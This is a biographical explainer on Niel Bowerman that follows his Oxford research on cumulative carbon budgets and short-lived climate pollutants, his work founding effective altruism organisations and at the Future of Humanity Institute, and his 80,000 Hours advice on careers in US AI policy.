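# Niel Bowerman: from climate physics at Oxford to career advice on AI at 80,000 Hours

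## Who is Niel Bowerman, and what did his climate research find?

Niel Bowerman is the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives free research and advice on careers that help with pressing world problems. (The name is the rough number of hours in a working life.) He trained as a climate physicist. According to 80,000 Hours' profile *Niel Bowerman*, he took a PhD at Oxford and planned to advise governments or NGOs on climate, but changed his plans after discovering effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and then tries to do it. He helped to set up 80,000 Hours, which co-founder Will MacAskill says was founded in October 2011. He was later Assistant Director of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre on humanity's long-term prospects. He joined the staff of 80,000 Hours in 2017, and Wiblin (2024) announced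 his selection as chief executive in *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours*. The charity's staff page, *Meet the team*, also describes him as a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, while the longer profile says more narrowly that he co-founded the Centre's outreach group.

Few public records cover his student years. The University of Oxford's *Cumulative carbon emissions targets for climate policy*, a case study of the impact of its climate research, lists him as a research assistant in 2009 and as a student sponsored by the Met Office, Britain's weather service. A public search found no catalogue record of his thesis, and none of these profiles gives its title or date, or says what his first degree was. He acknowledges a studentship from the Natural Environment Research Council in his 2011 and 2013 papers, so the research below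 is doctoral work or close to it.

### The carbon budget he started from

For about twenty years before the late 2000s, climate policy aimed to stabilise the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air at a safe level. According to the University of Oxford's physics department, nobody could settle what that level was. For any given concentration of carbon dioxide, researchers could build plausible models with two or three times the best-estimate eventual warming, and observations could not easily rule those models out. In 2005 the group around the Oxford physicist Myles Allen proposed asking instead how warm the world would get at its peak if concentrations rose and then declined. Observations constrain that peak much better. The group hypothesised that the answer implied a finite carbon budget for all time, provisionally a trillion tonnes for 2 °C.

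In April 2009 two papers in *Nature* made the case in detail. Allen led one and co-authored the other. His team ran simple climate models through 250 emission pathways and found that peak warming depends on the total carbon emitted, and hardly at all on when it is emitted or how high emissions rise in any one year. Emitting one trillion tonnes of carbon (1 TtC, or 3.67 trillion tonnes of CO2) gives a most likely peak of 2 °C of warming from CO2, with a 5–95 per cent range of 1.3 to 3.9 °C. Humanity had already emitted about half that amount of carbon.

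This is because a substantial fraction of the CO2 people emit effectively stays in the air for centuries to millennia. If emissions stopped, temperatures would stay close to their peak. So each tonne adds to what has already built up, and it matters little when it was emitted.

Bowerman extended this idea but did not originate it, and he was not one of the seven people who wrote Allen's 2009 paper. The University of Oxford describes his 2011 paper as showing that the 2009 results hold for a broader range of scenarios up to the year 2200. That description is fair but leaves out what the paper found about the speed of warming. When Oxford compiled its case study, the 2009 paper had 217 citations and Bowerman's had 10.

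### What the 2011 paper did

In *Cumulative carbon emissions, emissions floors and short-term rates of warming* (2011), Bowerman, Frame and colleagues examined two objections to a carbon budget. The first is that some emissions, such as those from food production, may be impossible to eliminate, and a fixed budget is hard to reconcile with emissions that never reach zero. The second is that a budget doesn't limit how fast the world warms before temperatures peak, which affects the cost of adapting. The team also asked whether the targets governments set for emissions in 2020 or 2050 help predict peak warming.

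Their model is small enough to describe in a paragraph or two. It runs in one-year steps from 1751 to 2500. The carbon part decides how much of each year's CO2 stays in the air: a tenth never leaves, a fifth drains away over roughly 200 years, 55 per cent diffuses gradually into the ocean and the land, and the remaining 15 per cent is gone within the year. The temperature part is one equation for the heat at the Earth's surface:

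$$a_1\frac{dT}{dt} = a_3\ln\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right) - a_0T - a_2\int_0^t \frac{dT(t')}{dt'}\,\frac{dt'}{\sqrt{t-t'}}$$

*T* is the warming, and *C*/*C*₀ is the amount of CO2 in the air relative to its pre-industrial level. The left side is the heat that warms the surface, which the team treats as the top 75 metres of the ocean. The logarithm is the heating from CO2, scaled so that each doubling adds 3.74 watts per square metre. The next term is the extra heat that a warmer surface loses, and the integral is the heat that sinks into the deep ocean. Warming also feeds back on the carbon cycle, so the model adds a little carbon to each year's emissions as the temperature rises.

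The team tuned the five uncertain constants against five constraints, including the twentieth-century warming attributable to CO2 and the historical record of CO2 in the air. They used the best-fitting set of constants for most of the runs. In the paper, "most likely" warming means the warming this set produces.

Next came the emissions. Each pathway follows the historical record, then grows exponentially, bends over, and ends in an exponential decline. By varying the growth rate, the final rate of decline and the two dates of transition, the team defined 12,750 possible pathways, with totals to 2200 of between 0.7 and 3 TtC. In most of them emissions never fall by more than 4 per cent a year; in a smaller number the decline is as steep as 10 per cent. From these the team drew 395 at random, all with emissions free to fall to zero, and tested how well six measures predicted peak warming:

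- total emissions from pre-industrial times to the moment of peak warming
- total emissions between 2010 and 2050
- the emission rate in 2020
- the emission rate in 2050
- the highest emission rate in any year
- the year in which emissions peak

The full emissions total was by far the best predictor of peak warming. Among pathways that peaked at the same temperature, either 2 °C or 3 °C, it varied by at most 0.10 TtC. The relationship is curved because heating grows with the logarithm of CO2, so each further tonne causes slightly less warming than the one before.

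Total carbon emissions from 2010 to 2050 varied by up to 0.22 trillion tonnes of carbon, because that total leaves out everything emitted after 2050. It is somewhat useful for predicting peak warming up to about 1.8 °C, where little is left to emit after mid-century. Emissions in 2020 predicted peak warming poorly, since they mostly reflect what the world was already emitting. The peak emissions rate and the year of the peak were almost no use for predicting peak warming.

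The 2050 emissions rate matters because so many governments had adopted targets for that year. Pathways in which warming peaked at 2 °C had 2050 emissions between 4.5 and 6.4 billion tonnes of carbon (GtC) a year, while at 3 °C the range was about 10 GtC wide. A small carbon budget leaves so little room for variation that all the pathways have to cross around mid-century, whereas a larger one lets them spread out. The narrow range at 2 °C also depends partly on the choice of smooth pathways with a single peak, as the team pointed out, and bumpier ones would probably have widened it.

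### When emissions cannot reach zero

An emissions floor is a level below which emissions cannot be cut. The team tested two kinds. A hard floor stays at 1.5 or 3 GtC a year forever. A decaying floor passes through 1.5 or 3 GtC a year in 2050 and shrinks exponentially, with a time constant of 200 years, as people find ways to remove the last emissions. These runs were separate from the 395. Adding floors gave 63,750 possible pathways, of which the team sampled a few thousand.

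An emissions floor makes it harder to decide which total to count. A total up to 2500 includes centuries of emissions from after warming peaks, which cannot have contributed to the peak. A total up to 2100 leaves out emissions that do matter, because the world is still warming then in all fifteen sample pathways the paper plots. Counting up to the moment of peak warming works much better, but not perfectly, because a floor spreads the same total over a longer time. Nature then removes more of it before the peak, which is slightly lower as a result.

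Total emissions from 1750 to 2200 were the best predictor of peak warming. Most of the temperature curves peak within a few decades of 2200, and the rest have nearly finished warming by then. One sample pathway doesn't peak until 2273 but reaches 99 per cent of its peak by 2200. Emissions after 2200 mostly keep the temperature steady. Bowerman and colleagues concluded that 2200 is a more natural horizon for climate policy than 2050 or 2100. They suggested that governments could divide one emissions budget among four periods (2010–2020, 2020–2050, 2050–2100 and 2100–2200) and move emissions between them as long as the total stayed the same.

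To check whether this depended on the best-fitting constants, they tried several thousand other combinations. The whole spread of likely warming for a total of 1, 1.5 or 2 TtC still looked much the same whichever floor they used.

However, if a hard floor is high enough, natural processes cannot keep up with the emissions, and CO2 and temperature are still rising when the simulation ends in 2500. The team left those runs out of the comparison because they don't show when the peak would come. The result for 2200 therefore covers only pathways that peak by 2500 and below 4 °C, so the abstract's phrase "regardless of the shape of emissions floors" is a bit too strong. The team argues that a society able to cut emissions so fast during this century could almost certainly reduce a fixed floor later if it had to. That seems reasonable for energy but is less clear for nitrous oxide from farming,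 an exception the team raised itself.

Floors do bite on the tighter targets, and the arithmetic is easy to follow. Take a hard floor of 1.5 GtC a year from 2000 to 2200:

- the floor alone emits 1.5 × 200 = 300 GtC, or 0.3 TtC
- the world had emitted about 0.5 TtC by 2000
- a budget of 1 TtC, the one that goes with 2 °C, therefore has 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 TtC left

That 0.2 TtC has to cover all emissions above the floor for two centuries, so emissions must fall very steeply, perhaps faster than any society could manage. Only three of the sampled pathways met the 1 TtC total with this floor. By the same calculation, a floor of 3 GtC would use 0.6 TtC and exceed the budget on its own.

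### How fast the world warms

To study speed, the team looked at the fastest rate of warming in each of the 395 pathways without floors, and the ranking of the measures changed completely. Pathways with the same fastest rate of warming could differ by a trillion tonnes or more in their total emissions, but by no more than about 1 GtC a year in their peak emission rate. *Reconciling cumulative and short-term targets for carbon emissions*, a 2010 conference abstract by Bowerman, Frame and colleagues, had already reported this link between peak emission rate and the fastest rate of warming.

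This makes physical sense because total emissions determine how much CO2 ends up in the air, while the emission rate determines how quickly it builds up. Temperature rises fastest at around the time CO2 is building up fastest, and emissions after their peak have little effect on the maximum rate of warming.

In the model, each extra GtC a year in the peak emission rate adds about 0.016 °C per decade to the peak rate of warming. A peak of 11.5 GtC a year corresponds to 0.20 °C per decade, so raising it by 2.5 GtC, to 14 GtC a year, increases the peak rate of warming to about 0.24 °C per decade. The paper therefore proposes basing policy on just two limits, one on total carbon emissions to 2200 to control how warm the world gets, and one on the peak emission rate to control how fast it warms.

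The model behind these figures covers only CO2, although it could be extended to include nitrous oxide, which also lasts a long time in the air. The team warned that the model may be unreliable above 3 to 4 °C of warming, where the carbon feedback is unlikely to stay linear, and that they had little confidence in its behaviour long after the peak. Leaving out other gases has a limited effect on the total budget, because most of them do not accumulate as CO2 does. It matters more for the result about speed, because methane and similar pollutants can change the rate of warming within decades.

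### Do cuts in methane buy time?

Bowerman's next paper as lead author was about short-lived climate pollutants, which are warming agents, such as methane and black carbon (soot), that leave the atmosphere far sooner than CO2. The Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the university, puts the half-life of methane at around a decade. Several prominent publications had suggested that cutting these pollutants immediately could contribute a great deal to keeping warming under 2 °C. The idea was attractive while talks about CO2 were going slowly.

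Bowerman, Frame and colleagues (2013), in *The role of short-lived climate pollutants in meeting temperature goals*, argued that emissions of pollutants such as methane in a given decade significantly affect peak temperature only if CO2 emissions are falling. While CO2 emissions are still rising, the peak is a long way off, and methane emitted today will have left the air well before then. Cutting that methane reduces warming over the next few decades but leaves the peak roughly unchanged. Once CO2 emissions are falling and the peak is near, the same cut does lower it. Cutting methane now rather than in a later decade may give governments more time to adapt, because it slows near-term warming, but it does not give them more time to cut CO2.

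According to this work's contribution statement, Allen and Bowerman designed the experiments, Bowerman carried out the modelling, and Allen, Bowerman and David Frame developed the model. Bowerman's share of the 2011 paper is not on record.

The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development (IGSD), which campaigns for cuts in short-lived pollutants, replied on the day of publication with *Study Confirms Need to Cut CO2 as Well as Short-Lived Pollutants* (2013). In it, IGSD's president, Durwood Zaelke, objected that the study had left out hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases used in refrigerators. He said cutting HFCs could avoid up to another 0.5 °C of warming by 2100, on top of the 0.5 to 0.6 °C that earlier research had attributed to black carbon, methane and ground-level ozone. He also argued that countries can cut these pollutants with existing technology and mostly under existing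 laws, that the cuts improve health and harvests, and that people already suffering from climate change need slower warming soon.

The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. IGSD agreed that CO2 cuts were essential and urgent, and it quoted with approval the paper's line about buying time for adaptation. The omission of HFCs is a fair complaint about the size of the benefit, but it does not affect the argument about timing, which depends on how long a gas stays in the atmosphere. Zaelke's figures are also for warming avoided by 2100, whereas Bowerman's claim was about peak warming, whenever it occurs. A climate model cannot settle the separate question of whether early success with soot and refrigerants makes governments more willing to act on CO2.

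Climate scientists have since built the distinction into their accounting. The usual conversion of short-lived pollutants into "CO2-equivalent" tonnes misrepresents their effect on temperature, so Allen and colleagues (2018), in *A solution to the misrepresentations of CO2-equivalent emissions of short-lived climate pollutants*, proposed a measure called GWP\*, which relates a short-lived pollutant's current emission rate to the cumulative total of CO2. The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly concluded that warming depends on cumulative CO2 and on the heating from other pollutants in the decades before warming peaks, as Jenkins, Cain and colleagues report in *Quantifying non-CO2 contributions to remaining carbon budgets*.

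## How did he move from climate policy to effective altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute?

Bowerman did some of the climate advising that he had planned to make his career. 80,000 Hours says he was a member of President Obama's Energy and Environment Policy Team and Climate Science Advisor to the Office of the President of the Maldives. The World Economic Forum also named him a "Global Shaper", a title for young people it considers promising.

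It isn't clear when Bowerman held the Obama post, or whether the "team" was part of the 2008 campaign, the transition or the White House, all of which had people working on energy. He was doing research at Oxford from 2009, so a part-time or voluntary role seems more likely than a full-time job in Washington. The claim rests on this one biography, and the shorter one now on 80,000 Hours' staff page mentions only the Maldives.

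The Maldives post is easier to put in context, although again only Bowerman's biographies mention it and neither gives a date. The islands are barely above sea level, and Mohamed Nasheed, president from 2008 to 2012, centred his foreign policy on climate. According to the Maldives President's Office, Nasheed set up an advisory council on how the country could become carbon neutral within ten years and adapt to a changing climate. The office also announced the appointment of Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer, as his climate adviser. A public search found no such announcement for Bowerman, who may have had a less formal role or served under someone else.

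He was an activist as well as a scientist, according to Wiblin. He probably gave the talk that opened a debate at a student climate conference in February 2010 on whether activists had added to the climate change problem. Oxford Podcasts lists the talk under "Neil Bowerman", and that spelling leaves a little doubt about whether he was the speaker.

### Earning to give, and why he chose something else

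He changed his plans after an event in Oxford held by Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. There he heard the case for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. According to 80,000 Hours, it immediately convinced him that he had to rethink his career. He considered going into finance, but several months later decided to work inside effective altruist organisations instead.

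The event has no recorded date, but it probably took place between November 2009, when Giving What We Can launched, and October 2011, when 80,000 Hours started. He helped to set up 80,000 Hours after the event. He was still publishing climate science in 2013, when his methane paper came out, well after he had become involved in effective altruism.

The argument for earning to give depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a charity pays £30,000 a year for a job, and the next-best applicant would do it 80 per cent as well as you. By taking the job you add only a fifth of a year's work, because the charity would have got the other four-fifths anyway. Now suppose you go into finance and donate £40,000 a year. That pays for one and a third workers whom the charity couldn't otherwise have afforded, so on these numbers the donation does more than six times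 as much good. A donor can also switch to a better charity next year, whereas someone who has trained for one cause may find it hard to move.

Someone can accept all of this and still choose direct work, because the result depends heavily on the next-best applicant. If nobody else would do the job, you add a full year's work rather than a fifth. If you are also twice as productive as the people the charity could hire with your money, you add the equivalent of two workers, and donating no longer does more good. New organisations are often in this position. They may have few applicants who understand their aims, and more money does not help much if there is nobody suitable to hire. A founder may also bring in other donors and staff, which is worth more than one person's salary. A job in finance may itself do harm, and people surrounded by well-paid colleagues may gradually become less willing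 to give.

Bowerman's own reasons are not on record, but the case for direct work fit his circumstances unusually well. He was already in Oxford when a small group there was starting several organisations.

### What he helped to start

The first of these was 80,000 Hours itself. An anecdote from a commenter under Wiblin's announcement gives some idea of how Bowerman helped. The night before the official launch of either 80,000 Hours or Giving What We Can, a crowd of volunteers needed food. Bowerman went back and forth between two neighbouring restaurants, using each one's price to bargain down the other's, and eventually handed over the phone so they could settle it between themselves. The commenter warns that some details may be wrong, but this is the only account of Bowerman's work in those years that doesn't come from a professional biography.

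Bowerman's role at the Centre for Effective Altruism is less clear. The Centre began as the shared legal home of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. His older profile lists him only as a co-founder of its outreach group, but Wiblin agrees with the staff page that Bowerman co-founded the Centre itself and worked there. Wiblin was once the Centre's executive director, and MacAskill, who helped found it, sat on the committee Wiblin was writing for, so both were in a position to know and seem to have accepted the broader version. But all of these accounts come from 80,000 Hours, and none cites a founding document. 80,000 Hours also credits Michelle Hutchinson with the Centre's "operational set-up".

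Both versions can be true if several people built different parts of the Centre at about the same time and all count as founders. The claim about the outreach group is safer because it is specific and comes from the account written closer to the events.

There is less evidence that he was a founder of the Global Priorities Project, a small policy group. According to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a chronology compiled by outsiders, the project started in January 2014 as a pilot within the Centre, with the researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord as its key members. Bowerman certainly worked there by September of that year, when he listed the project and Oxford's physics department as his two affiliations on a policy brief.

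### The 2014 brief on technological risk

That brief, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), shows what had replaced climate among his concerns, or at least among those of the group he had joined. Its seven co-authors included MacAskill, Ord, Cotton-Barratt and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the institute. A listing at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, under Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bostrom and colleagues (2014), has the same seven names. (It too spells his name "Neil", which makes the Oxford podcast a little more likely to be his.)

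The group discussed four technologies that could cause a global catastrophe:

- synthetic biology, which could let terrorists design pathogens
- geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate
- distributed manufacturing, which could put weapons production beyond government control
- artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to think and plan across all the domains that humans can

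Geoengineering was the topic closest to Bowerman's training. The worry was that a single country might pump sulphate particles into the air to cool the planet without anyone understanding the side effects, which could include drought and damage to the ozone layer. There is no record of who wrote which part.

On AI, the group relied on a 2012 survey of leading researchers. The researchers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within two decades, and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. They thought a very good outcome was the most likely, but gave a 7 per cent chance of an extremely bad one.

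Bowerman and his co-authors argued that markets and governments would both neglect such dangers. Everyone benefits from preventing a global catastrophe, so no single country has enough reason to pay for it. Nobody can learn by trial and error from an event that has never happened. Companies that would bear the cost of regulation lobby against it, while the people who would benefit are scattered and many are not yet born.

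They also estimated what was at stake in money:

- the world economy produced about $70 trillion a year, which at a 3 per cent discount rate makes all future output worth more than $2,000 trillion today
- a catastrophe that destroyed a tenth of this would cost $200 trillion
- a 10 per cent risk spread over a century is 0.1 per cent a year
- 0.1 per cent of $200 trillion is $200 billion a year

The 10 per cent figure is the weak point because it comes from a poll of people at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, who presumably worried about the subject more than most experts do. The $200 billion is also the value of removing the risk completely. A policy that removed one per cent of the risk would be worth $2 billion a year, still much more than governments were likely to spend on most of these problems.

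The group made cautious recommendations because it thought it was too early to aim at specific outcomes. Governments could commission an independent review, modelled on the Stern Review on the economics of climate change. They could also give scientists an anonymous way to report safety concerns, and require laboratories doing dangerous research to insure against catastrophic accidents.

### At the Future of Humanity Institute

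Bowerman was not yet listed as a member of the institute in September 2014. By April 2016 he was speaking for it in Brussels, so he probably became Assistant Director in between. He had left by October 2017, when 80,000 Hours announced that he was its director of special projects.

The institute was founded in 2005 and drew on philosophy, mathematics and science. Its early work was largely on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve thinking. AI became a major focus around the turn of the decade, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing humanity's potential) in 2009. Its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became his 2014 bestseller, *Superintelligence*. The institute hired technical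 AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, so AI was already a major focus when Bowerman joined.

His job was to run operations, raise money and explain the research to the media. Fundraising mattered a great deal because the institute's two main sources of money were running out during the years when Bowerman was probably there. By Sandberg's reckoning, the Oxford Martin School and an insurance company, Amlin, supplied 80 per cent of its funding from 2005 to 2016. The School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of the School's direct funding, although Sandberg records another £1.2 million through a related School programme between 2012 and 2014. Amlin provided £0.9 million for joint research, which ended in 2016.

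Operations at Oxford could also be slow. Sandberg recalls that in the institute's last years, an administrator invented a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it.

80,000 Hours says that Bowerman "contributed to" the institute raising an additional £3 million and roughly doubling in size, and that it could then hire more researchers on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. The institute's own figures make these totals believable. In 2015 its researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, and €2 million from the European Research Council, together about £2.6 million at the exchange rates of the time. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* reports a further £1.4 million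 in new pledges and says the institute grew by a third in one year, to about 24 people, including research associates and support staff. To have doubled, it would have had to start with about 12 people and grow by half before 2016.

It is unclear how much of this was Bowerman's doing. Sandberg links the rise in funding to the success of *Superintelligence*, and the biggest awards of 2015 went to named researchers for particular projects. Bostrom alone received $1.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's money, as well as the European grant. Such funders mostly back the researcher, but someone still has to find the opportunities, write much of the paperwork and make sure the money can be spent. The available sources don't specify which grants Bowerman worked on, or which of them make up the £3 million.

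Raising even a small share of the £3 million could have justified his choice of career. If a tenth of it would not have come in without him, he added £300,000, equal to seven and a half years of the £40,000 donations in the example above. But if *Superintelligence* would have brought in the money anyway, his fundraising added little, and the case for his job depends on his work in operations and communication.

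The hires are better documented. In 2016 the institute hired Miles Brundage for AI policy and Jan Leike for technical AI safety, although Leike soon moved to DeepMind, the London AI company. Piers Millett, who had been acting head of the United Nations unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, became the institute's first international policy specialist on biotechnology. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists a September 2016 grant of $115,652 for Millett's work from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American funder.

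Bowerman appears only once in the Future of Humanity Institute's review of that year, for giving evidence on the ethics of AI to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. The hearing, on 21 April 2016, was mostly about robots: who is liable when one causes harm, whether the law could treat one as having intentions, and whether Europe needed a robotics agency. In remarks quoted in EU Reporter's *Rise of the robots*, Bowerman spoke more broadly. He urged the EU to take a global view because "some AI advances will be destabilising", or might be, and some nations might adapt badly. He said the EU could lay down frameworks that favoured stability, wellbeing and economic progress. The advice was general, but giving it was close to the job he had once planned, advising governments on climate.

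The institute closed in April 2024, more than six years after he left. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the closure followed what the institute's parting statement called "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's philosophy faculty.

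## What did he advise people who wanted to work on US AI policy?

Bowerman rejoined 80,000 Hours in 2017, having worked on its team in 2013. According to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), the charity hired him as a full-time specialist in AI policy, meaning work on how governments and other institutions should handle the development and use of AI. That first job was narrower than the title "director of special projects" suggests. The charity thought AI policy was one of the most important and most neglected careers it could recommend. It also used the post to test having general advisers refer people to a specialist. If that worked, it would hire specialists in other fields.

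In 2018 he surveyed 134 people in the effective altruism community about what stopped them going into AI policy. The main obstacle was not knowing which specific options were open to them, followed by too few qualifications and too little money. He advised 46 people that year. In its detailed review of 2018, 80,000 Hours guessed that specialist advice was at least as good as general advice, but said it was too early to tell. It judged the survey only moderately useful and thought interviewing experts might have taught it more. Staff who wanted to write publicly about AI policy also kept running into arguments over how to frame it, so they published less than planned.

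Bowerman's work later spread across the organisation. He wrote in his Effective Altruism Forum profile that his role changed from quarter to quarter. He spent most of his time on strategy, then on special projects, the job board and parts of the charity's operations. The profile lists him as director of one-on-one programmes and the job board.

In late 2017 the job board highlighted about ten jobs, and the staff knew of no clear case of anyone changing jobs because of it, so they didn't plan to invest more. A year later it was adding over 50 vacancies a month and sending employers 5,000 clicks. By the time Bowerman was selected as chief executive, Wiblin put the figures at about 400 jobs and 75,000 clicks a month, and said the charity knew of at least 200 roles filled. Wiblin credits Bowerman with helping to oversee that growth and helping the advising team nearly double the number of calls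 it typically completed in a year.

Bowerman also led the charity's review of 2021 and 2022. In it, 80,000 Hours (2023) reported three times as many advising calls in 2022 as in 2020, and three times as many clicks on the job board. (The core staff grew from 14 to 25 full-time equivalents in those two years, so some of the increase simply came from having more people.)

Clicks show interest in the jobs. The 200 filled roles are better evidence, but some of those people would have found the same job anyway, and some employers would have hired someone nearly as good. When 80,000 Hours rated career changes in 2018, it reduced its own credit for reasons like these, sometimes by 20 per cent or less and sometimes by 80 per cent or more. Reductions of 20 and 80 per cent would turn 200 roles into 160 or 40, although the charity didn't design these reductions for job placements. The number of placements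 may be higher than 200, because not everyone reports back.

Not every job on the board is meant to do much good directly. Bowerman told a forum user that the board includes some roles for their "career capital", meaning skills, contacts and credentials that help someone have more impact later. He said it wasn't feasible to show how much each job was listed for that reason.

### The case he made in 2019

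Bowerman's article on AI policy careers came out in January 2019 as *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*. The version now online, 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), is a revision from July 2023, and 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* still lists him as the author. The summary of the argument barely changed, but some details below, such as the names of fellowships, come from the revision. 80,000 Hours' announcement of the article said he had spoken with three senior US officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and researchers at AI companies as part of the research.

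The first premise is that the US government will probably play a key role in how advanced AI is developed and used. Governments tend to get involved when a technology changes society quickly, and the US military depends on staying ahead technologically. The government spends about $6.4 trillion a year, roughly the combined revenue of the world's 19 largest companies. It can also tax, regulate, bring antitrust cases and make firms put its contracts first.

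Bowerman argued that one of the main dangers is a race that neglects safety. A company or country that wants to get ahead has a reason to spend less on safety and more on making its systems powerful. If its rivals do the same, all of them may end up worse off, even by their own standards, than if they had credibly promised to share the benefits. Believing that a rival is racing can be enough to start a race.

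Governments can intensify or prevent such a race through controls on foreign investment, visa rules for AI researchers, research spending and agreements with each other.

Politicians have to cover every subject, so they rely on specialists to help set priorities and carry out decisions. Bowerman therefore thought good outcomes were more likely if more of those specialists understood AI and cared about its long-term effects. In an early passage reprinted by Giving Compass, a website for donors, 80,000 Hours added that it had not seen governments engage much with the more speculative, long-term risks. The 2023 revision omits that sentence and instead quotes President Biden on managing the risks of AI.

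Most of the mid-level and senior officials he consulted could describe a time they had done a lot of good, though the charity couldn't check their accounts. They said they had done good more often by stopping harmful policies than by getting good ones adopted.

Bowerman also tried to put a number on their influence by dividing the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year by the number of people at each level:

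- $4.6 million a year for each of the 370,000 federal employees in Washington
- $142 million for each of the 12,000 political appointees and members of the Senior Executive Service, the top layer of the permanent civil service
- $425 million for each of the 4,000 political appointees alone

The text gives the budget as $1.2 trillion, but these figures are correct only with the $1.7 trillion that a later note gives for 2022. With $1.2 trillion, an appointee's share would be $300 million. More importantly, the method credits the same dollar to a junior official, a manager and an appointee, who cannot all control it. Bowerman called the method a very rough heuristic and guessed that it greatly overstated junior staff's influence.

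He used the same reasoning to compare government with earning to give, which he had turned down himself. Everyone wants more money, but far fewer people want to influence a government budget. He therefore expected someone in a government job to influence more dollars than they could donate from a similarly competitive job in industry, even after accounting for government money being less flexible.

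Reaching a senior post is the hard part. In what the article calls a very simplistic model, the average federal employee in Washington spends 6 per cent of their career in the Senior Executive Service. The article doesn't show the calculation, and its headcounts suggest a lower figure, since 7,000 posts among 370,000 employees is about 2 per cent. But if people who reach the service stay for a fifth of their careers, a 2 per cent average means that one employee in ten eventually gets there. Bowerman also used a one-in-ten chance of reaching a senior role to estimate how many people the field needed. He wanted at least 20 senior officials who understood advanced AI, which would take about 200 entrants.

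### Who should do it, and how

The article is for thoughtful Americans with good judgement who can build relationships and put up with a large bureaucracy. They should have, or be able to get, a degree from a top school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning. People in Washington rely heavily on credentials because they often have to judge strangers quickly.

As revised, the article ranks seven ways to start, with a warning that the order is very uncertain and depends on the person:

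1. a job in policy or machine-learning research at a leading AI company
2. a fellowship that comes with a government job, such as TechCongress for mid-career technologists
3. postgraduate study focused on policy for advanced AI
4. a job at a Washington think tank
5. an internship or staff job in Congress, with the aim of joining a relevant committee
6. a prestigious law or master's degree, followed by a federal job
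7. contract work for one of the government's advanced research agencies, whose programme managers often control $10 million a year or more

Bowerman advised starting a government career at an AI company. He thought AI companies would matter more than the government in the short term, had fewer senior people, and taught their staff more about AI. He also expected that moving from a company into government later would be fairly easy.

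He advised against starting at the bottom of a federal agency, where promotion is slow, or joining the military just to work on AI. For people who wanted a degree first, he suggested law at Yale, Harvard or perhaps another top-six school, a policy subject at a top-six policy school, or machine learning at a top-ten computer science department. He said anyone who could get into a top-ten computer science PhD should consider technical safety research instead. Officials also suggested becoming the mentee of someone who was rising quickly and making yourself indispensable to them.

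The article lists several drawbacks. Government pays much less than business, and ambitious people often work up to 80 hours a week. Staff may have to carry out policies they disagree with, and most of their work will have nothing to do with AI. People who aren't willing to wear a suit every day should probably do something else. Recent drug use, dual citizenship or many close foreign friends can make it harder to get a security clearance.

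The article recommends a job in Congress over an entry-level agency job because it offers better connections and teaches more. But it recommends going there during or after a master's, unless the person has a reason not to do one. Suppose a 23-year-old American with an economics degree has to choose between a security studies master's at a top school and a junior job in the office of a member of Congress. On this advice, the graduate should take the master's, intern in Congress along the way, and start full-time work two years later with a stronger credential.

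### Might they achieve little, or make things worse?

Bowerman thought the median person who followed his advice would have little impact. To have a large one, they would need to reach an influential post at the right time and then make the right decisions. AI would also have to bring major dangers or benefits, and the coordination problem would have to be solvable but would not resolve on its own. There would also have to be critical junctures, moments when a decision sets events on a course that is hard to change later. He thought all of this was unlikely to happen together, but he still recommended the career because the impact could be so large if it did.

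Invented numbers can illustrate the gamble. If each of the five conditions independently had an even chance of holding, one person would have a 1 in 32 chance of making a difference. Sending 200 people would not make success almost certain, because the three conditions about AI and the world are the same for all of them. There would be a 1 in 8 chance that all three hold, in which case about 50 of the 200 would make a difference, and a 7 in 8 chance that nobody would. The case for sending them therefore depends on how much good those 50 would do, which Bowerman never estimated.

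In a footnote, he raised a further doubt about critical junctures. The industrial revolution may well have been one, but a clever and motivated person alive at the time would probably have struggled to make it go better in the long run.

He drew on his old field, climate, to judge whether countries could agree on AI. Nations had discussed limits on carbon emissions for about three decades while emissions kept rising. The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989 and led to deep cuts in the gases that destroy the ozone layer, although those gases were much cheaper to replace. He thought AI might be easier to deal with than CO2 if only a few governments and companies could afford to build the most advanced systems, but harder if being ahead brought large rewards.

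His answer to the worry about speeding up a race is much less detailed. He accepted that some kinds of government involvement could make a race worse and told readers to be careful, but didn't explain how to tell which kinds. The article lists investment controls, visa restrictions and research funding as relevant to a race without saying whether more or less of each would help. Restricting a rival's access to technology, for example, might slow the rival down or convince it that a race is on.

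Bowerman also admitted that he didn't know how far concern about AI's long-term effects would lead someone to make better decisions than a typical talented official. Much of the case for sending such people into government depends on this. He instead gave general advice to be honest, avoid scheming and protect confidential information.

### How the advice has changed

He was right that the US government would matter. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide that 80,000 Hours published in November 2025 and has since updated, describes how President Trump rolled back broad controls on advanced chips that year and turned to promoting AI at home. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate considered a narrower version but voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, Trump issued an executive order to weaken state AI laws through lawsuits and conditions on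 federal funding.

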